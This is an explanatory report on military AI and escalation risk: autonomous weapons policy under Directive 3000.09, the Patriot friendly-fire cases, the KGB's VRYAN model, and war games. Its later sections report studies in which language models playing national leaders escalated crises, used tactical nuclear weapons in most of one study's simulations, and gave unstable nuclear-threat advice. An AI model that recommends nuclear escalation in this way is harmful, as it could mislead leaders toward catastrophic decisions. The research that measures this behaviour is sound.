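When the advisory board wrote its report, the New START treaty still limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. AI can still help each country count the other's missiles, but the two countries no longer have an agreed limit to compare the count with.

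## Autonomous conventional weapons and unintended escalation

Most of the weapons that armed forces are now automating are conventional ones, such as drones, air-defence missiles and uncrewed boats. None of them could destroy a city, but one that fires at the wrong target could start a war between nuclear-armed countries, or widen a war that their leaders were trying to contain.

### How a machine could start a fight

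The simplest way an autonomous weapon could cause unintended escalation is by mistaking an airliner or a neutral ship for an enemy. A weapon can also fail in conditions that nobody tested. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) lists causes of failure that range from coding errors and jamming to "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". People make such mistakes too, but a software fault is present in every copy of the weapon, so a whole fleet could make the same mistake at about the same time.

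Opposing systems can also react to each other faster than people can intervene, as has already happened in stock markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down steeply within minutes, before they recovered most of the loss. Regulators found that an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall. Rival armed forces have no shared authority that could halt both sides at once.

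A conventional weapon might also hit something that serves nuclear forces, such as a radar that watches for both aircraft and missiles, and the victim could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only mildly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia would have more reason to fear a nuclear attack if the drones were American.

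### An invented clash between two patrols

Suppose Northland and Southland each keep four armed, uncrewed boats in a strait that both countries claim. An officer ashore on each side watches the boats and can switch them off, so both countries have a human on the loop. The boats follow simple rules:

- Southland's boats turn on their targeting radar when a foreign vessel comes within 5 kilometres, and fire at any vessel that jams it.
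- Northland's boats jam any targeting radar that follows them for five seconds. If a missile hits one of them, the others attack the boat that fired it and the coastal radar station that supports it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A current carries one of Northland's boats to within 5 kilometres of a Southland boat, which turns on its targeting radar. |
| 5 seconds | Northland's boat jams the radar. |
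| 7 seconds | Southland's boat fires a missile. |
| 25 seconds | The missile sinks Northland's boat. The other three fire at the Southland boat and at the radar station, 40 kilometres away. |
| 3 minutes | The last missiles destroy the station and kill its staff. It was also one of the radars that warn Southland of a nuclear attack. |

If each officer needs 30 seconds to understand an alarm, both are too late to prevent the first sinking. Northland's officer then has about two minutes to order the missiles to destroy themselves, if they can receive such an order. But she can switch off only her own side's weapons, and all she knows is that Southland has just sunk a boat without warning. If she stops first, she could lose her other three boats.

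The danger comes from how these rules interact. None looks reckless by itself, since turning on a radar is an ordinary precaution and jamming a radar is less aggressive than shooting at it. Neither country could have found this danger by testing its own boats, because the other's rules are secret.

Leaders would still decide whether to go to war, and they may find it easier to overlook the loss of a machine than of a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In the strait, the deaths at the radar station and the gap in Southland's warning system would make such restraint much harder.

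Small changes to the rules would stop the escalation. Northland could require an officer's approval before its boats attack targets on land, or Southland could forbid its boats to fire in response to jamming. The two countries could also agree not to jam each other's uncrewed craft, as RAND Europe suggested in its study for the British government.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Among the best-documented deaths from a largely automatic weapon are those of three airmen in the invasion of Iraq. American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and at incoming missiles, shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, investigated the Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It found three main faults:

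- The electronic system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves worked badly, as earlier exercises had already shown.
- Batteries received too little information from other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be very much on its own.
- The Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

This training encouraged automation bias, but it was meant for the heavy missile attacks that the Patriot's designers expected, which would leave a crew no time to deliberate. It did not suit a war in which Iraq fired only a few ballistic missiles over several weeks, while the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries.

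The board pointed out that these numbers gave the batteries millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. A system that made one such mistake per million encounters would make about two in two million. A test of that system with 10,000 encounters would have a 99 per cent chance of showing no mistakes, and officials could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem did not exist.

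The Patriot also performed well in its main role, stopping ballistic missiles. The board judged that it had stopped eight of the nine it engaged and probably the ninth. The board wanted to keep automation but recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

People supervised the Patriot batteries in 2003 and could have refused to fire. A British military inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A person with a minute to decide, little outside information and training to trust the machine is a weak check on it. Because both aircraft belonged to the coalition, the mistakes could not widen the war. If a battery had shot down a Russian aircraft instead, Washington would have had to persuade Moscow that it was an accident.

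### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Congressional Research Service says that American policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, although news reports often claim it does. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for developing and using these weapons, but it does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

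#### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can vary with the weapon, the type of war and even from one function to another in the same weapon. For example, operators have less time for judgment when a ship's gun must stop a missile within seconds than when a drone is searching a town for a vehicle.

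A person can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, then releasing it to find its targets, without controlling each shot. Both automated patrols in the strait could therefore satisfy the rule. However, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which is a stricter rule than the one in the directive's text.

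Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for not defining the "appropriate" level of human judgement in either the 2012 or the 2023 version of its policy. The Pentagon has a case for flexibility, since a fixed definition would fit some weapons badly. But leaving the level undefined also makes the rule very hard to break, because officials who want a weapon can nearly always argue that its level of human judgement suits the task.

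#### Two senior reviews

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

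| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it. | Demonstrations show that operators can exercise it. |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences. | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring changes that could cause failures. |
| Testing | The developers have suitable plans. | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. |
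| Training | Planned use leaves room for human judgement. | Operators and commanders have training and doctrine that explain the weapon's limits. |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed their review. |

A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings requires new reviews. The officials must consider what an adversary might do to the weapon, such as jamming it, but they are not required to consider how an adversary might interpret its actions, which is the main question for escalation.

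The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior reviews, along with systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, provided they attack only objects, not people. A missile-defence system like the Patriot would probably qualify for this last exemption.

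Another exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. American boats like those in the strait could therefore be allowed to defend themselves without senior review of how they might interact with an opponent's boats. The case for these exemptions is that defensive weapons need to be fast and that militaries have used some of them for decades. But defensive weapons caused the deaths in 2003, and an opponent may not see a shot fired in self-defence as defensive.

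In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, and Breaking Defense quoted an expert who said that developers had not known how to start the process. The 2023 revision explained the steps and set up a working group to advise on them. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, described most of the changes as minor clarifications.

#### Testing

Weapons that are exempt from senior review must still be tested. The Department of Defense requires testers to run realistic trials against opponents who adapt, and to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that appears only when the parts of a system operate together. After a software change, they must check that the safety features still work. An AI weapon that kept learning in the field would need repeated tests.

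Weapons must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get input from an operator. This rule is probably the directive's most useful protection against escalation, since it bars a drone that loses its target from searching for another one across a border. It would not have helped in the strait, where each boat did what its commander had intended.

Under the directive, "minimizing" failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. A relative standard is sensible because any weapon that can fire could hit the wrong target. But the directive gives no number and does not specify whether the acceptable level should be lower near a nuclear-armed country, where one mistake could do far more harm.

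#### The waiver and the reports to Congress

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but not the testing rules or the rule on human judgement. The deputy secretary would probably be most tempted to use the waiver in a crisis, when commanders want new weapons quickly and an accident would be most dangerous.

Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to disclose more:

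| Annual defence act | What the Pentagon must send to the defence committees |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | An explanation of any change to the directive, within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 | A yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received waivers |
| Fiscal 2026 | Notice of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration |

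The waiver notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The duty to notify also applies to "any successor directive", according to the statutory text that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by replacing Directive 3000.09. But Basumallik and colleagues found that the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Congress also does not have to approve a waiver, and a notice that arrives after 30 days could easily come after the weapon's first use.

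### The 2026 revision and the fiscal 2027 bills

The 90-day update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 had apparently not appeared by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. His memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year.

The White House wants the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. In the same memorandum, it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly-fire deaths.

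Gallego also suggested that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident. If an American weapon killed people in a country that hosts American troops, the host might close its bases or airspace to them. An adversary would therefore have a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into attacking the wrong target. The same trick could draw two countries into a war that suited a third.

Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons in any case, but he thought Congress should require by law that humans exercise judgement over the use of force. Commanders do not want weapons that shoot their own troops, but they may be less careful about a weapon that works as planned and alarms the other side.

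The Pentagon is funding and organising autonomous warfare faster than it is updating its rules. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, up from $225 million. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) quotes Republican senator Joni Ernst saying that the policy "has to scale with it".

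In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. A single headquarters could make testing and training more consistent, but the mission statement mentions neither.

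The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would put much of the directive into law and add detail. Apart from its clause on nuclear launch, the draft requires autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.

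The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most valuable proposal, because near misses are much more common than disasters, and the warning failures of 1979 and 1980 led to improvements because investigators could reconstruct them. For autonomous weapons, such a record might show that two countries' drones had begun reacting to each other before anyone fired.

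According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would leave the final judgement on testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft does not mention the directive's waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

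The House committee's version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. This would help to assign blame after an accident. The Senate's requirement for a means of ending an attack could do more to prevent accidents, if the attack lasts long enough for someone to use it.

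### The House of Lords inquiry

A special committee of Britain's House of Lords spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons. In its December report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee accepted that AI could make weapons more accurate and protect soldiers, but thought the government had not yet kept its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI.

The committee was surprised that the British government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one. It also wanted the government to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, improve how it buys AI, and lead negotiations on international rules.

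The committee's strongest advice was that Britain should lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It argued that AI could leave less time for decisions, and that an enemy could hack a system or corrupt its training data. Officials might also treat a statistical pattern as an established fact. Any of these could lead a country to use nuclear weapons by accident or in a crisis it had misunderstood.

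The government replied in February 2024. It declined to adopt a definition and argued that existing law already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee. It also repeated its promise of human political control over nuclear weapons. This fell well short of the committee's proposal, because the promise allows AI in the networks that inform a launch decision.

The government had some reason to avoid a definition, since a poor one could cover old defensive weapons or miss new ones. But without one, Parliament cannot easily check the government's assurance that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. British rules issued later in 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. That phrase is about as flexible as the American one.

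### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American argument over autonomous weapons became a contract dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It later asked the companies to allow their AI to be used for "all lawful purposes", and Hegseth's January strategy extended this demand to AI contracts in general.

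Anthropic was willing to change some of its terms for the Pentagon but refused to let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) attributes the dispute partly to the company's questions about how the military was using Claude. Officials feared that Anthropic might object to particular operations. American forces had reportedly used the model in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

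Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, barred defence contractors from working with Anthropic and allowed up to six months for the transition. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A district court blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused the company's request to suspend them.

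Both sides had a reasonable concern. A government cannot easily plan a war if a supplier may withdraw its software halfway through, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But Anthropic knew a lot about how its model fails, and the Pentagon had ranked slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment in its own strategy. A company that believes its product is unsafe for a particular use would normally be expected to tell the customer.

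The dispute mattered less for autonomous weapons in practice than it appeared to. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Even if a contract had allowed this, Directive 3000.09 would still have applied, so a weapon run by Claude would have needed tests and, in most cases, two senior reviews. The refusal would have added a safeguard, which would have mattered most if the Pentagon waived or weakened its own safeguards.

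The June memorandum went further in the government's favour. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool in battle. But a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model would also need approval to make a substantial repair.

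### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, a day after Trump's order, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. NOTUS writes that the strike was a mistake and that the school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS also cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war.

These are press accounts, not official findings, and they do not establish that AI selected the school. Both reports could be true but unrelated. If the military's database listed the building wrongly, an officer working with paper files could have made the same mistake.

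AI could still have contributed by increasing the pace. A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds, though each target may have received much longer because many teams work at once. Staff who must approve more targets have less time to notice that a building has changed its use. To establish AI's role, investigators would need to know who last checked the target's entry, whether the software showed how old the entry was, and how long anyone spent on the target. The Senate committee's proposed records of targeting data and logic would preserve some of this information for autonomous weapons.

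Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover a program that recommends a building to a planner, who then assigns a piloted aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some of the most influential military AI under the rules for testing and review. It could also overwhelm the reviewers unless the Pentagon limited the change to software that greatly narrows a commander's choices.

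### The Geneva talks

The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and the talks led up to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

States entered the conference with widely different positions. About 30 countries had called for a ban, along with 165 private organisations. In September 2025, 42 states declared that a draft text from the talks was a sufficient basis to begin negotiations. The United States did not support a ban and preferred a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. Britain relied on existing law, and Russia had objected to "meaningful human control" as a legal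 standard.

The US government defends autonomy in weapons partly on the grounds that it can reduce error. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated identification and tracking could help weapons hit military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians. A 1988 incident gives this argument some support. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

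Machines could also hold fire longer than people. A frightened sailor may fire first to save his life, but a navy can program an uncrewed boat to take the first hit. That rule would have prevented the clash in the strait, with the loss of one boat. But a navy has to choose such a rule, and commanders who expect to lose their boats may prefer to have them shoot back.

More accurate weapons can still hit the wrong target more times if armed forces attack more often. Suppose automation cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but the number of strikes rises from 100 to 1,000. An opponent would then have ten accidents to forgive instead of two.

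The Geneva talks deal mainly with the laws of war, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Those laws do not require a country to avoid frightening a nuclear-armed opponent. In the strait, every target was military and no civilian needed to die. A treaty that only made autonomous weapons obey the laws of war could leave both patrols free to operate as they did.

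## Computer advice in crises and war games

Even software that only gives advice can be dangerous, because it can persuade leaders that an enemy is about to attack or that a risky move will succeed. The best official case study is of a Soviet computer program from the Cold War. Newer evidence comes from war games, including some in which AI models command both sides.

### The KGB's computer model

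In the early 1980s Soviet leaders repeatedly warned that the United States might be preparing a nuclear attack, and American analysts mostly dismissed the warnings as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, examined both the Soviet fear and the American dismissal of it. The board reviews intelligence work for the president but cannot give orders to the agencies. It read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The report became public in October 2015, when the National Security Archive obtained it after a 12-year effort, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

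The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed the program in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It held 40,000 weighted data elements covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data. The state planning committee added secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

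The program fixed the strength of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against that number. The Politburo, the small group that ruled the Soviet Union, reportedly received the results once a month.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

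KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger. Under that assumption, a weak Soviet economy counted as evidence of a coming American attack, regardless of what American leaders intended.

The result also depended on the weights. Suppose Southland scores itself against Northland in the same way, using only missiles and industry. Its missile force is 60 per cent as strong as Northland's, and its industry is 30 per cent as strong. Southland scores 45 if the two count equally, but 37.5 if industry counts three times as much as missiles. The second score is below the KGB's danger line, even though neither country has changed.

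Nearly all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected they found numerical answers especially convincing. The program's alarming results also had some basis, since American simulations built to resemble VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed.

It is unclear how far the score influenced the Politburo. The program apparently had no link to military plans, and the board found no evidence that leaders had prepared any action based on its results. But the report includes a claim, with the source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. That may have been the view of a few KGB officers.

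### How the KGB's reports fed the alarm

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. Headquarters wrote the list of signs in a hurry. In London, officers had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and from 1983 they had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new.

None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed that an attack was close, but they sent whatever fitted the list. In March 1984 they sent Moscow a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, using a story from a British newspaper. They also reported a local appeal for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

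Leaders demanded more reports because they were afraid, and the reports made them more afraid. Some of this material went into the KGB's database, usually without its context or exact source. An official in Moscow might have thought that officers in the field were independently confirming the danger, when they were only answering his questions.

The worst moment came during Able Archer, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, grounded most other flights and moved nuclear weapons to the units that would use them. The board had little doubt that the Soviet military was truly worried, though it could not tell how deeply. The program's score of 45 dates from 1984, so it cannot explain the alert by itself. Soviet military doctrine favoured striking first if an attack seemed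 imminent, which made any such mistake more dangerous.

A later official history by the CIA (1997) puts more weight on other causes. Soviet leaders remembered Hitler's surprise attack of 1941, and they exploited the war scare for political purposes at home. These explanations are compatible with the board's, since a government can exaggerate a fear it really has.

American analysts had no such program and made the opposite mistake. They wrote in two 1984 assessments that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The board thought the evidence did not justify such confidence. It wanted analysts to set out several explanations and weigh each by how likely it was to be true and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it.

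Suppose analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that an enemy's alarm is propaganda and a 20 per cent chance that it is real. Taking propaganda seriously might mean cancelling an exercise for nothing, but ignoring real alarm might lead to nuclear war, so the government should plan for the less likely explanation. A program that reports only the most likely explanation, or a single score, leaves out the information leaders need to make this choice.

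### RAND's 2020 war game

American officials were also interested in automated strategy at the time. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes a war-gaming system that RAND had developed for the defence secretary's office. The system covered conventional and nuclear war, and computers could play any or all of the sides.

In a later game, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), people decided how much to leave to the machines. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), RAND's interview with the lead author, Yuna Wong, describes a scenario in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. Wong wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that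 speed.

RAND reports that in its war game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. Giving machines more autonomy is a risky way to signal resolve, because it leaves a country with less control over what happens next. RAND expected machines to be particularly bad at recognising when an opponent is trying to calm things down.

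The team also concluded that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones, probably because attacking them would kill people. But replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily make a country look less committed to its allies.

One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it would happen. To show that autonomy caused the escalation, researchers would have to repeat the game with similar players and slower systems. Players also know that nobody will die, and they come expecting to act. RAND's public summary names neither the players nor a sponsor, so it does not show whether any government asked for the work. The team recommended more games and more study of how new weapons could cause escalation.

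### Crises played by language models

Researchers can now repeat a war game hundreds of times by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the roles. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, models led invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, models in a war game between the United States and China could be more aggressive than human experts. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they used are obsolete.

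Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the best-known newer experiment in 2026. Leading AI models commanded opposing nuclear-armed states through crises lasting many turns. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulations. Threats more often provoked escalation than made the other side yield. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew.

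Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the same thing and did not. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. They tried three versions:

1. Each side set its own goals. The crisis ended without war, although there were nuclear demonstrations.
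2. One side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides still found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
3. The same side also received an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suspect that the goal caused the escalation. Payne thinks it comes from the models themselves, and the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training texts that contain much more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Livermore's test cannot settle the question because it included only a few runs of each version. It also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since Payne's players had assigned goals and chose from a menu of moves, while Livermore's players could write any move they liked.

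A better experiment would test one model in one crisis under all four combinations of set or free goals and fixed or free moves. League and Dawson estimate that this would take a few hundred runs, so it should be among the cheapest useful studies in the field. Until someone does it, the 95 per cent figure can't be generalised from one game to AI as a whole.

Repeating a game many times does not remove a model's bias. In a set of Napoleonic war games at Livermore, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the model was reproducing the historical record.

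### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The largest of these tests appeared in August 2026. The research centre CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote its 151 short scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation in a crisis. The rest concern arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them.

Jensen and colleagues turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying which country made the decision and sometimes adding sentences that made the situation more threatening. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

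Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up no more than 2 per cent of any model's answers, and none of those from Anthropic's Claude. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This is not necessarily bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made less difference than changing the country. It raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, and had no clear effect on the other models.

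Many answers changed when the researchers simply asked again, with the options in a new order.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, some not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Gemini was the most consistent model, but not always the most cautious. On the escalation prompts, it recommended both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model.

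This instability would matter to a military staff. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that advice. Asking five times raises the chance of seeing it at least once to 67 per cent, and the officer could then show the president only that answer.

Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so their results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than people. They asked only in English and tested particular versions of the models, some of which have since been replaced. The fixed options also left out answers the models preferred. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

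The low rate of nuclear use here and Payne's 95 per cent conflict less than they appear to, because the benchmark counts single answers, while Payne counted crises in which either side used a nuclear weapon. If a crisis required 40 decisions, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be 55 per cent. Decisions in a real crisis also depend on each other, since one side's threat changes the other's next move. A model that rarely chooses nuclear use in single answers might still be dangerous over a long crisis.

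### From advice to a decision

In Payne's simulations, a model's choice took effect immediately. A model on a military staff would produce a page of text, which officers could correct, combine with other advice or throw away. The added risk from bad advice depends on two chances:

risk from bad advice = chance that the model gives it × chance that leaders follow it when they would otherwise have chosen better

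Current tests measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, but not how often leaders would follow it. If a model recommends a needless nuclear threat in 20 per cent of crises, its advice leads to such a threat in 1 per cent of crises if leaders follow it one time in 20, and in 10 per cent if they follow it half the time. Automation bias would make leaders more likely to follow the advice, and a crisis might increase that likelihood further.

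A model can also influence leaders without recommending anything. It might leave out a diplomatic option, list a nuclear threat first, or describe an enemy's exercise as "preparation". The pledges of human control over nuclear weapons would not prevent this, except perhaps those that cover "informing" a decision. Researchers could study the effect by giving a model's advice to some experienced officers but not others, then comparing their choices. Jensen and colleagues list research on people and machines working together as a next step.

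### The case for exploring escalation with models

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, opposes giving AI any authority over nuclear weapons but wants military planners to use it. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he imagines the United States considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base. A model might estimate a 68 per cent chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Planners would treat these estimates as one source of advice among several.

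Planners already have to guess how an enemy will react, and human guesses are often poor. A model can work through hundreds of possible wars in hours and might find a danger that the staff missed. Peters argues that if models can predict an enemy better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

But it is very hard to find out whether they can. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 10 per cent of the days when they forecast a 10 per cent chance of rain. There have been too few nuclear crises to do the same check, so a planner who saw "10 per cent" could not know whether 1 or 40 per cent was closer to the truth.

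Heritage's own simulations show how easily such numbers can become policy advice. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both sides of a war over Taiwan in 2030. They ran four versions of the war 100 times each, randomly varying factors such as the leaders' appetite for risk. In the basic version, China won 32 per cent of the wars and the United States 21 per cent. In a version with more American short-range nuclear weapons in the region, the United States won 35 per cent and China 19 per cent. Keay and Peters concluded that the United States should have more of these weapons and consider using them first.

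The result weakly supports that advice. One model, GPT-5.1, controlled both countries, so neither side could really surprise the other. Its instructions included the theory the exercise was meant to test and material from an earlier game with 15 human players. Running the game more times makes the percentages more precise, but they still describe what GPT-5.1 writes after reading that theory.

The figures are also a reason not to strike first. When the United States used nuclear weapons early, it won about a quarter of the wars, roughly four percentage points more than in the basic version. But the share of wars with all-out nuclear exchanges rose from 2 per cent to 13.7 per cent. Keay and Peters do not explain how 100 runs produced 13.7 per cent.

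### What is known about military use

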